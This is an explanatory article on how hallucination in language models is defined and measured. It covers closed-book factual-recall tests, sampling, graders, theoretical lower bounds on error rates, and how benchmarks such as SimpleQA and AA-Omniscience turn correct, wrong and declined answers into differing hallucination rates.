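# Defining and measuring hallucination in language models: factual recall, single correct answers, and fluent error versus nonsense

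## What a factual-recall test measures

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Its developers train it on an enormous body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. In the process, the parameters come to store a good deal of factual information. The model can then answer questions about history, law or chemistry. Many of its answers are right, but others are false and read just like the right ones. Researchers call these false answers hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe them as "overconfident, plausible falsehoods".

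Researchers use "hallucination" in several ways. Some apply it to every response that misses the right answer, and others to any statement that departs from a document the model was supposed to follow. The differences are easiest to see in the simplest kind of test, a list of short factual questions that the model must answer from what it learned in training, without a search engine or reference material. Researchers call this factual recall, or closed-book question answering.

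### Why one question draws several answers

A language model builds each answer one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time rather than retrieving a single stored reply. At every step it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The software picks one by a weighted random draw, called sampling, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given the tokens before it. Suppose that, for a question about a prize, the model has a 50% probability of giving the right name, 30% of naming another scientist and 20% of answering "I don't know". A user who asks once sees only one of these answers. If the user asks a hundred times, in a fresh conversation each time, the right name appears about fifty times.

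Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates (3 July, 15 June and 1 January), all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Responses to the same request can vary even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token and the text should in principle be the same each time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports an experiment in which Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The variation came from rounding.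 A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Because the chips round at each addition, different orders give slightly different totals. When the company fixed the order, all 1,000 texts were identical. Both birthplaces are correct, since Queens is part of New York City, so responses can differ in wording without differing in correctness.

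A factual-recall test measures the chance of a right answer. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) defines this as p, the probability that one run of a fixed question gives an output that passes a fixed check. If every run starts from an empty conversation, repeated runs are like tosses of the same weighted coin, and a single response is the result of one toss.

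Asking a model the same question repeatedly gives a better estimate of p. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's models each question 100 times and took the most common answer. The more often that answer came up, the more likely it was to be right. This is one way to measure calibration, the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

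### One question from start to finish

The questions in that experiment came from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short questions that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published in 2024. One of them reads: "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (IEEE is a professional body for engineers.) The test's makers chose Michio Sugeno in advance as the designated answer, which other authors call the reference or gold answer. In this case it matches the official record, an awards booklet that lists Sugeno as the recipient for work on the theory of fuzzy sets (IEEE, 2010).

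The model receives the question and returns one sampled response. The response may be "Michio Sugeno", or it may be "John J. Hopfield", a realistic mistake because IEEE (2009) lists Hopfield as the previous year's recipient. The model may also abstain, meaning it declines to answer, for example by saying "I don't know".

A grader then decides whether the response is correct. In SimpleQA, the grader is a language model that receives the question, the designated answer, the response, and a page of instructions with worked examples. It returns one of three verdicts: correct, incorrect or not attempted. Under these instructions, the misspelt name "Michio Sugano" counts as correct as long as it clearly refers to the same person. A wrong answer counts as incorrect even if it is hedged, as in "I think it was John J. Hopfield, but I am not certain".

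A single verdict is weak evidence about a model, since another sampled answer to the same question might have been graded differently. The test therefore averages over questions, and the expected score is the mean of the model's chances of answering each one correctly. If the answers are sampled independently, the standard deviation of the score from one run to the next is at most 1/(2√N) for N questions, or about three quarters of a percentage point for 4,326 questions. Scores on long tests are steady enough in practice that some testers run them only once. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which presents a 6,000-question test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reports results from a single run because ten runs on a sample of models showed very little variation.

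A stable average score does not show whether a model misses the same questions each time. One model might have an even chance of being right on every question, while another is always right on half of the questions and always wrong on the rest. Both should score about 50%, so a test that samples each question once cannot distinguish them. Asking again would often correct the first model's errors but never the second's.

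### Why tests bar search and supplied documents

The term "closed-book question answering" comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020). Most earlier systems either received a passage containing the answer or searched for one in a collection of documents. Roberts and colleagues compared searching for a passage to taking an open-book exam. They took question sets that came with supporting documents and gave Google's T5 models only the questions, as in an exam where students must rely on memory. On TriviaQA, a quiz dataset, the 220-million-parameter model answered 23.8% of questions correctly and the 11-billion-parameter model answered 42.3%. Because the models had no documents to consult, Roberts and colleagues could interpret the gap as a difference in how much the models had stored and could retrieve.

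A factual-recall test measures what a model has stored in its parameters only if the model can't use a search tool. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cuts OpenAI's test down to 1,000 checked questions. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 55.3% correctly without tools. With tools, performance on the same questions was nearly perfect. A score obtained with tools depends on how well a system finds and reads web pages, and hardly at all on what is in its parameters.

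A model that misses a closed-book question may have failed to retain the fact, or its training text may never have contained it. The recall test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) makes the second explanation less likely by using only answers that Wikipedia supports, on the assumption that they probably appeared in the model's training text. That assumption is reasonable, but a given model may not have been trained on the relevant page.

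A model can answer correctly without recalling the fact. It may reason its way to the answer, and Haas and colleagues classed 3.7% of their questions as needing some reasoning, such as working out the gap between two dates. It may also guess, though a blind guess at a birthday is right only about once in 365 tries. Guessing succeeds much more often when only a handful of answers are plausible.

Jackson and colleagues argue that recall still matters even though many products now come with search. A model with more stored knowledge needs slow and costly tools less often, and a model that does not recognise an acronym will search for the wrong thing. This is a good reason to measure recall, but a closed-book error rate does not predict how often a chatbot with a search engine will mislead its users.

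### Three choices behind a published rate

A hallucination rate depends on the questions, the grader, and the definition of hallucination. Changing any one of these can change the rate substantially, even when the model stays the same.

A model's measured hallucination rate depends on the questions it is asked. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026), the same three small models answered questions from three public datasets, and one person labelled all 900 answers by the same rules. The hallucination rate was 30.3% on TriviaQA and 72.3% on HotpotQA, whose questions require the model to combine several facts, so neither figure is the models' general hallucination rate. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), the probability of hallucination carries a subscript, μ, for the distribution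 of inputs, and it has no value until μ is specified. Test makers also often choose questions because models fail them. SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models got wrong, so its error rates are a poor guide to everyday use.

The grader may be a person, a string-matching rule or another language model. Roberts and colleagues used a rule that ignored capitals, articles and punctuation but otherwise required an exact match. It failed the response "katherine kiernan maria mulgrew" because the designated answer was "kate mulgrew", the same actress. A language model can allow for such differences, but it needs instructions on what to count as an error. Valjakka and colleagues distinguish two criteria. Factual correctness faults only claims that are false or contradict the reference, while faithfulness faults any claim that the reference does not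 support. Suppose the response to the award question is "Michio Sugeno, for his work on fuzzy sets". This passes on factual correctness, but the designated answer is only a name, so a strict faithfulness grader would mark the response as a hallucination even though it is true and slightly more informative.

Results also depend on how a test counts wrong answers and abstentions. Jackson and colleagues reported that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, answered 39% of their questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. The two figures add up to more than 100% because the hallucination rate is a share of only the questions the model did not get right. The model gave wrong answers to about 49% of all the questions. Models also differ widely in how often they abstain. On SimpleQA Verified, GPT-4o attempted 97.0% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 only 35.5%, so Claude Opus 4's results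 depend heavily on whether the tester counts abstentions as failures.

Four definitions of hallucination are in use, and they part company here:

- **Any failure to give the designated answer.** *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* calls a response a hallucination whenever it does not pass the check for correctness.
- **A confident wrong answer.** *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering test with human graders, treats hallucinations as a subset of errors and does not include cautious replies among them.
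- **A confident wrong answer, classed by whether the model can reach the fact.** Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, separate errors that disappear under some rewording of the question or change of sampling settings from errors that persist through all of them.
- **A departure from a specified source or world.** For Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, a response hallucinates if it makes a claim that is false in a reference world, which the tester has to specify and which may be a document, a database or the real world.

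These definitions can classify the same response to the award question differently. "I don't know" is a hallucination if any failure counts, but not if only confident errors count, and it makes no claim about the award that could be false in any reference world. If the model answers "John J. Hopfield" without hedging, Kim and colleagues would ask the question again before classifying the answer. If the model never named Sugeno and sometimes expressed doubt, they would record uncertainty rather than hallucination. Even the correct name can count as a hallucination. Suppose the model is given a document that wrongly lists Hopfield as the 2010 recipient, and that document is the sole authority. "Michio Sugeno" is then false in the specified world, so it is a hallucination under Liu and colleagues' definition, though a grader using SimpleQA's designated answer would mark it correct.

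## The view that any failure to give the designated answer is a hallucination

The broadest of the four definitions needs only a question and an answer key. Write q for the question, a for its designated answer, and p(a | q) for the probability that a language model, asked q once, responds with a. Every other response is a hallucination, so:

probability of hallucination = 1 − p(a | q)

Suppose the question is about a person's birthday and the correct answer is 3 October. The model gives the correct date with probability 0.55, a wrong date with probability 0.30, "I don't know" with probability 0.10 and garbled text with probability 0.05. Its hallucination probability is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45.

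A user would react very differently to the responses counted in that 0.45. A wrong date may mislead the user, "I don't know" prompts them to look elsewhere, and garbled text is plainly useless. A model that gave the right date 55% of the time and otherwise answered "I don't know" would score 0.45, the same as one that gave a wrong date the other 45% of the time.

The average of 1 − p over the questions in a test is the miss rate, the share of questions on which the model does not give the designated answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports SimpleQA results for two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the remaining 63.2%. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined 2.6%. The miss rates are 84.0% and 79.4%,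 so by this definition GPT-5-mini hallucinates slightly more, although it gave about a quarter as many wrong answers.

### Three ways to estimate the probability

A tester with access to a model's token probabilities can multiply them to get the probability of any particular string, but a fact usually has several wordings. Suppose the model in the example writes "October 3" with probability 0.28 and "3 October" with probability 0.27. Because a response can't be both strings, the probabilities add up to 0.55. A tester who looked up only "October 3" would report a hallucination probability of 0.72. *Inside-Out* (2025), which compares what models know with what they express, makes the same point with "NYC" and "New York City". Nobody can list every acceptable sentence, so this method tends to overstate hallucination. The method is even harder to use on models that write out their reasoning before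 they answer, because the tester would have to sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to the right date.

Repeated sampling avoids the summing because the grader accepts any wording of the right date. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) uses eight responses per question, partly because token probabilities are unavailable for most commercial models. Eight responses give only a rough estimate for a single question. If p = 0.55, the standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 8), or about 18 percentage points, and with 100 responses it is still about 5 points.

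Greedy decoding takes the least compute. It generates one answer at temperature zero, always choosing the most likely token, and can give a very different result. Suppose all the wrong dates in the example are in May and begin with "May". That is then the most likely first token, at 0.30, ahead of "October" at 0.28 and "3" at 0.27. Greedy decoding therefore produces a wrong date, although the right date is nearly twice as likely as all the wrong ones together. If the model had only one wording for the right date, greedy decoding would produce it every time, because a string with more than half of the total probability has the most likely token at every step. The test would therefore record a hallucination either always or never, although the true probability is 0.45. A model with p = 0.55 and a single wording on every question would miss 45% of a test when sampled and none of it under greedy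 decoding.

Sampling would also almost never produce the greedy text of a long response. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which the most likely word at each step has probability 0.45. The chance of sampling the most likely word ten times in a row is 0.45¹⁰, or about 1 in 3,000.

A model's own probabilities cannot replace an answer key. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) found that responses with higher probability are often more likely to be correct when compared across different questions in a dataset, but that probability did not reliably indicate which of several responses to the same question were correct.

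Repeated sampling fits the definition best because it measures what a user gets by asking once. The estimate holds only for the tester's settings, because changing the temperature changes p.

### One correct output or a set of them

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, give the strictest form of the definition. They describe a formal world in which a function f gives the only correct output, f(s), for every input string s. For example, if s is a question about whether a shark is a fish or a mammal, f(s) is "Fish." They treat a language model as a function h that also returns one output per input, so p(a | q) is always 0 or 1. A model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of its training, there is at least one input on which h(s) differs from f(s).

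The proof that no model can escape this for every possible f uses diagonalisation, the method Georg Cantor used to show that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. We can list every model at every stage of its training as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and every possible input as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. We can then construct f so that f(s₀) differs from what h₀ returns for s₀, f(s₁) differs from what h₁ returns for s₁, and so on. Every model is then wrong on at least one input. If f(sᵢ) instead differs from the outputs of all the models up to hᵢ for sᵢ, every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. The argument covers any list of models that a computer program could generate, which includes every model that runs in a practical amount of time.

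The theorem is correct, but it has little bearing on how often a real model errs. The proof constructs f only to contradict the models on the list, and nothing suggests that a register of birthdays resembles it. As *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* points out, such results concern the worst case over all possible ground truths. A model can err on infinitely many inputs and still have a hallucination probability (the 0–1 risk in statistics) close to zero, because those inputs can together have a tiny probability of coming up.

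The proof also relies on counting every mismatch as a hallucination. A model that responds "I don't know" to everything differs from f on almost every input, so it hallucinates by the formal definition even though it never asserts anything false. If abstentions did not count as hallucinations, that model would be a counterexample to the theorem.

Requiring a single correct output is too strict for questions with several good answers. *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, a survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), instead uses a set, F(q), of acceptable responses to the question q. Any response outside the set is a hallucination, so the hallucination probability is 1 minus the total probability of the responses in F(q). For the birthday question, a set containing every wording of 3 October again gives 0.45. Adding "I don't know" to the set lowers the figure to 0.35, so whether abstention counts as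 hallucination depends on the choice of set.

Li and colleagues concede that their formalism compares strings and not meanings, so it counts a correct paraphrase as a hallucination if the paraphrase is missing from F(q). Their formal definition is also wider than the one they give in words, which covers only "seemingly plausible" responses, because it includes garbled text, which lies outside F(q).

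A crude version of the test can work well on short answers. *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering* (2023) labels a response a hallucination if it does not contain the reference answer. Three people checked 100 responses to TriviaQA questions, and the majority agreed with the rule's label on 98 of them.

Some questions have a range of more and less likely answers instead of a single correct one. For these, *Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI* (2024) uses probability to define a set of acceptable answers and counts any answer outside it as a hallucination. The set must contain at least a share 1 − ε of the answers that the true process behind the data would generate. If ε is 5%, even a perfect copy of that process could hallucinate up to 5% of the time.

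### The arbitrary-facts model

Xu and colleagues' theorem shows that errors must exist but not how frequent they are. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a bound on the rate in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and Kalai and colleagues extended it to prompts and abstentions in a 2026 *Nature* article.

Their arbitrary-facts model is a simplified world in which facts follow no pattern. Each prompt, such as a request for someone's birthday, has a fixed set of possible answers. The correct one is chosen uniformly at random, independently of all other prompts. A birthday has 365 possible dates, 364 of them wrong. The training text contains no errors, since every response in it is either the correct date or an abstention.

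In this model "I don't know" is a valid response, so the error rate differs from 1 − p(a | q). In the birthday example, the error rate would be 0.30, or 0.35 in a variant of the theory that counts gibberish as an error. The two are equal only if the designated answer is the only valid response, as in a multiple-choice exam without an "I don't know" option. For that case, the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* expresses the error rate as the average of 1 − p(a | q) over all prompts and proves a lower bound on it that does not require calibration.

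A trigram model, an old type of language model that predicts each word from the two words before it, shows how that bound works. Suppose the prompts "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…" are equally common, and the only possible completions are "her mind" and "his mind". The last two words of both prompts are "out of", so the model must assign the same probabilities after each. Whatever those probabilities are, it is wrong half of the time.

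The main result concerns facts that appear only once in the training text. Suppose the text states a birthday 1,000 times, and 200 of those statements are the only mention of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is then 20%. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate from this rate the chance that the next item in a sample will be new. If 20 of a birdwatcher's last 100 sightings were of species seen only once, roughly one in five of the next sightings should be of a new species. By the same reasoning, about 20% of future birthday questions will be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen, provided that the questions come up with the same frequencies as in the training text.

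For those people, the model has no information that favours one date over another, so any date it gives is wrong with probability 364/365. If the training text always states a date, a calibrated model must also state one. It therefore errs on about 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%, of the questions. These errors are on facts missing from the training text, and the model may have perfectly memorised the 200 facts that appeared there once.

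The full theorem states that, with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. The third term can make the guarantee much weaker than the short version of the result implies. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% for a million training examples and about 19% for a billion. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is close to the singleton rate, so no general lower bound can be much higher than that rate.

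The model gives some responses a probability above 1/364, and δ is the gap between how often its own output falls in that group and how often the training text does. Pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, tends to make this gap small, because a model with a large gap could usually reduce its prediction error by rescaling its probabilities. Later training can widen the gap. If a model always abstains where the training text always gives a date, δ equals 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. The bound therefore applies to pretrained models but not necessarily to the chatbots built from them.

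The conclusion depends less on other assumptions. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real training text does not consist of dialogues with the same mix of questions that users ask. It also contains errors and many different phrasings of the same fact. They expect all of these departures to raise the error rate, so the lower bound would still hold.

The bound covers only one source of error. Country capitals appear many times in a large body of text, so their singleton rate is near zero, and the theorem doesn't explain why models rarely get them wrong. References to books and articles also tend to appear repeatedly, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of titles.

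Two later papers examine which assumptions the original 2023 result needs. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that it does not need calibration. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. If every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and true statements are rare, a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. A larger training set alone will not prevent this.

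The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true suits birthdays but not science, where known results make some new claims more plausible than others. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues drop this assumption in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026). They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and varied the singleton rate, which is the share of facts that appeared once in the training data. Models trained with a higher singleton rate consistently made more correct new predictions. A high singleton rate therefore goes with more statements beyond the training data, but how many of those are false depends on the subject, and for birthdays nearly all of them are.

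### Tests of the bound

In the main experimental test, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) first trained bigram models, which predict each word from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. They varied how often statements repeated, so that the share of facts seen only once ranged from 0% to 100%. As that share increased, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. The rate stayed well below the share of once-seen facts. The theorem allows this because its bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

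Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned small T5 and GPT-2 models on invented biographies and again found less hallucination where fewer facts appeared only once. They also deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training. This cut hallucination by roughly 40% in the smallest T5 model but raised it in the GPT-2 models, where hallucination fell, by 8–10%, only when the repetition came early.

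These experiments measured hallucination in statements the models generated freely. Miao and Kearns separately measured how often the models failed to correctly complete prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is", and that error rate barely changed when free-form hallucination fell by 40%. The prompted error rate is the measure closest to 1 − p(a | q), so evidence for the bound is not necessarily evidence about scores on a factual-recall test.

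Two studies of larger models looked for a link between how common a fact is and how often models get it wrong. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) examined how often models invent authors for academic papers. In computer science, better-cited papers had fewer invented authors, with a correlation of about −0.47 that was almost the same under three formulas for the hallucination rate. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found almost no relationship (a correlation of −0.04) when models had to match medical terms to codes in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of clinical concepts.

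Neither result settles the matter, because both studies used proxies for how often something appears in training data. One used citation counts, and the medical study used 100,000 hospital discharge summaries, which may bear little relation to how often a numerical code appears in that data. Testing a leading model directly would require counting the facts that appear only once in its training data, which few people outside the developer can do. For now, the evidence supports the direction of the effect in small models, but not the claim that a 20% singleton rate produces a 20% error rate in a large one.

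### When one correct answer is not enough

The probability p describes a single attempt, but many uses require a model to be right every time. If someone asks the model in the birthday example eight times, it will almost certainly give the correct date at least once (99.8%), but the probability that it is correct all eight times is less than 1%. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* calls these properties availability (at least one correct answer) and robustness (all answers correct).

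*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built around this difference. It has 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. The Google researchers ran 18 models six times on every prompt and used the results to estimate a model's chance of getting all four prompts in a family right on four tries each, or 16 correct responses out of 16.

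The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when all 16 responses had to be right. The best on that stricter score, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. When one correct response in 16 was enough, all five scored 100%. Requiring all 16 to be right also spread the models further apart. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter score.

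If every response had the same independent 97% chance of being right, all 16 responses in a run would be right only about 60% of the time. The actual figure is much higher because failures cluster on particular prompts. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from prompts a model failed on all six runs, and half from prompts it sometimes got right.

The test measures little factual recall. Visual perception errors account for 73% of the wrong answers, and Kelly and colleagues present it as a test of reliability rather than hallucination. Its scoring still follows this section's definition exactly, since it counts refusals, empty responses and answers cut off by a length limit as failures. Of the failed responses, 95% were wrong answers, 3% were refusals and 2% hit the length limit. Counting every non-answer as correct would have swapped only three pairs of neighbours in the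 ranking.

### The case for the definition and the case against it

The best argument for the definition is that it requires little judgement. Once the questions, the answer key and the grader are in place, nobody has to decide whether a response sounded confident or whether the model "knew" the fact. Another laboratory can repeat the measurement and should get the same figure within sampling error. The definition is also simple enough to use in proofs, and both Xu and colleagues' theorem and the multiple-choice bound depend on treating everything except the correct answer as a failure. That treatment is also right for some practical purposes. A program that has to enter a date in a form cannot do so correctly if it receives a wrong date, a refusal or nonsense, although only the wrong date is likely to go unnoticed.

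The main objection to this definition is that it applies "hallucination", a word that suggests only error, to ignorance and gibberish as well. Under the 1 − p definition, a model that gives the right date 99.9% of the time and abstains otherwise still has a hallucination probability of 0.1%. Language models give at least a small probability to every possible token, so they always give some probability to false answers. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) classes this as prediction error and reserves "hallucination" for a false claim that receives enough confidence to pass as fact.

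The merged figure can also improve when the model gives more wrong answers. If the model in the example picked a date at random instead of saying "I don't know", its hallucination probability would fall from 0.4500 to about 0.4497, because one guess in 365 would be right. But its probability of giving a wrong date would rise from 0.30 to almost 0.40.

How much this matters depends on how often models abstain. On Humanity's First Exam, they almost always answer, so the miss rate is close to the rate of wrong answers. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions, and its miss rate ranks it below a model that gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. The quantity 1 − p is a sound measure of how often a model fails to give the designated answer, so "miss rate" is an accurate name for it. Calling it a hallucination rate is misleading unless the tester also reports the separate rates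 of wrong answers, abstentions and garbled output, which for the birthday question are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05.

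## The view that only a confident wrong answer is a hallucination

A narrower definition counts only the wrong dates in the birthday example as hallucinations, so the model's hallucination probability is 0.30 rather than 0.45. People who hold this view argue that a confident wrong date looks just like a right one, so the reader has no reason to check it, whereas an abstention is a warning.

Jackson and colleagues made this case when Artificial Analysis launched its AA-Omniscience test in November 2025. They wrote that "factual information should never be made up", and contrasted factual questions with programming, where an attempt that might fail can still be useful. The contrast is fair, because a programmer can usually run the code to see whether it works, while someone who asks for a date often has nothing to check the answer against. In their paper, they add that a model which recognises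 the limits of its knowledge can pass a question to a search tool instead of answering from memory.

*HalluScore* gives the most explicit version of this definition. It defines a hallucination as an unsupported statement about the real world that the model presents as fact, and treats any other incorrect output as only an error. "I don't know" and wrong answers given with visible doubt are harmless errors. For example, one of the test's 827 Arabic questions asks in which year the singer Mohammed Abdu sang with Umm Kulthum, though the two never performed together. A model that names a year has hallucinated, one that replies "I don't know" has only failed to answer, and one that points out the false premise is right.

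Human annotators applied these rules to the responses of 17 models. The share of responses with a factual hallucination ranged from 25.2% for GPT-5 to 85.0% for Noon, a small Arabic model. The rates are high partly because the researchers dropped every candidate question on which two or fewer models hallucinated, which left 327 of 1,153, and then wrote 500 more around the weaknesses they had seen. A response without a hallucination can be a right answer, a hedged wrong answer or an abstention, so GPT-5's low rate could come from knowledge, caution or both.

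### Three-way grading

To separate knowledge from caution, a tester has to count abstentions apart from wrong answers. Wei and colleagues do this in SimpleQA with three verdicts. A response is "correct" if it fully contains the designated answer and does not contradict it. It is "incorrect" if it contradicts the designated answer in any way, even with a hedge. It is "not attempted" if it neither gives the designated answer in full nor contradicts it.

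One of their example questions is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The designated answer is Wout Weghorst. A response that names Weghorst and adds that van Dijk may also have scored counts as incorrect, even though it contains the right name and expresses doubt about the wrong one.

The grader's instructions work through harder cases with a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, Malia and Sasha:

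- "Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" is correct. Doubt does not count against a right answer.
- "Malia" on its own is incorrect, because it implies a complete list. A response that names Malia and admits to being unsure about the other child is not attempted, although it gives the reader the same name.
- A response that declines to give the names but adds that Obama has three children is incorrect. With "two" in place of "three", it is not attempted.

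An abstention keeps a response from being graded incorrect only if the rest of the response is consistent with the designated answer. A hedge such as "around" can also keep a wrong number from being graded incorrect, though it would not do the same for a wrong name. If the designated answer is 120,000 citations, "100k" is incorrect, but "around 100k" is graded as not attempted, on the grounds that a rough figure neither confirms nor contradicts the exact one.

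### Four rates from the same answers

Three verdicts allow several error rates, and each of them has some claim to the name "hallucination rate". Write c, i and n for the shares of questions that a model answers correctly, answers incorrectly and does not attempt, so that c + i + n = 1. Then:

- miss rate = i + n
- wrong-over-all rate = i
- wrong-over-attempted rate = i / (c + i)
- wrong-over-missed rate = i / (i + n)

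The miss rate belongs to the broad definition. The other three count only wrong answers as hallucinations and differ in what they divide by.

The results that Wei and colleagues published in 2024 are too old to show what current models know, but they illustrate the arithmetic well. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly, and did not attempt 1.0%. Its miss rate is 60.8 + 1.0 = 61.8%, its wrong-over-attempted rate is 60.8 / 99.0 = 61.4%, and its wrong-over-missed rate is 60.8 / 61.8 = 98.4%. The table gives the same calculations for three other models from that year.

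| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect (wrong-over-all) | Miss rate | Wrong-over-attempted | Wrong-over-missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | 61.8% | 61.4% | 98.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 36.1% | 71.1% | 55.5% | 50.8% |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% | 57.3% | 53.0% | 83.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 75.3% | 19.6% | 94.9% | 79.4% | 20.7% |

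Whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks better depends on the definition of hallucination. GPT-4o has a lower miss rate, by about 9 percentage points, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a lower rate of wrong answers, by 6 points among attempted questions, 25 points among all questions and 48 points among missed ones. For every 1,000 questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 93 fewer right answers and 247 fewer wrong ones than GPT-4o. Someone who thinks a wrong answer does more harm than an abstention would probably prefer Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results.

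Even if only wrong answers count as hallucinations, the ranking of models depends on whether the error rate is calculated over all questions or only those the model answered. Claude 3 Haiku gave the fewest wrong answers of the four models because it declined three quarters of the questions. But almost four in five of the answers it did give were wrong, the highest share in the table. o1-preview gave more than twice as many wrong answers as Claude 3 Haiku, but they made up the smallest share of answers given by any of the four models.

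The choice among these rates depends on what someone wants to know. A company planning to offer a model to customers needs the wrong-over-all rate, which gives the share of customers' questions that will get a wrong answer if those questions are like the ones in the test. A reader who already has an answer on the screen needs the wrong-over-attempted rate, because the declined questions no longer matter. The wrong-over-missed rate shows how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to produce the right one. The wrong-over-all rate is the miss rate multiplied by the wrong-over-missed rate (for GPT-4o, 0.618 × 0.984 = 0.608), so a model can give fewer wrong answers by answering more questions correctly or by declining more often.

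### The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis publishes the wrong-over-missed rate under the name "hallucination rate". The company tests most major models soon after release, so readers are likely to see its figure in coverage of a new model.

The original AA-Omniscience questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. The instructions are to give just the answer, with a note that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong, so a model that guesses is going against its instructions. HalluScore's prompt calls for a short and realistic answer and does not mention the option of declining.

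A grading model then returns one of four verdicts. Besides SimpleQA's three, Jackson and colleagues use "partially correct" for a response that is accurate but at the wrong level of detail. If the designated answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. Partial answers count as missed but not as wrong:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

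In the first results, from November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%, because Grok 4 more often declined to answer when it did not have the answer. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of only 26%, with an accuracy of 16%.

Claude 4.5 Haiku missed 84% of the questions and gave wrong answers to 26% of those, or about 22% of the whole test, less than half of GPT-5's 49%. This advantage came entirely from the questions it declined to answer. Leaving partial answers aside, about 58% of the answers it gave were wrong, against 56% for GPT-5, so a reader had about the same reason to doubt an answer from either model, even though GPT-5's hallucination rate was three times as high.

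Artificial Analysis has since replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had made public, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. The company also uses a newer grading model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

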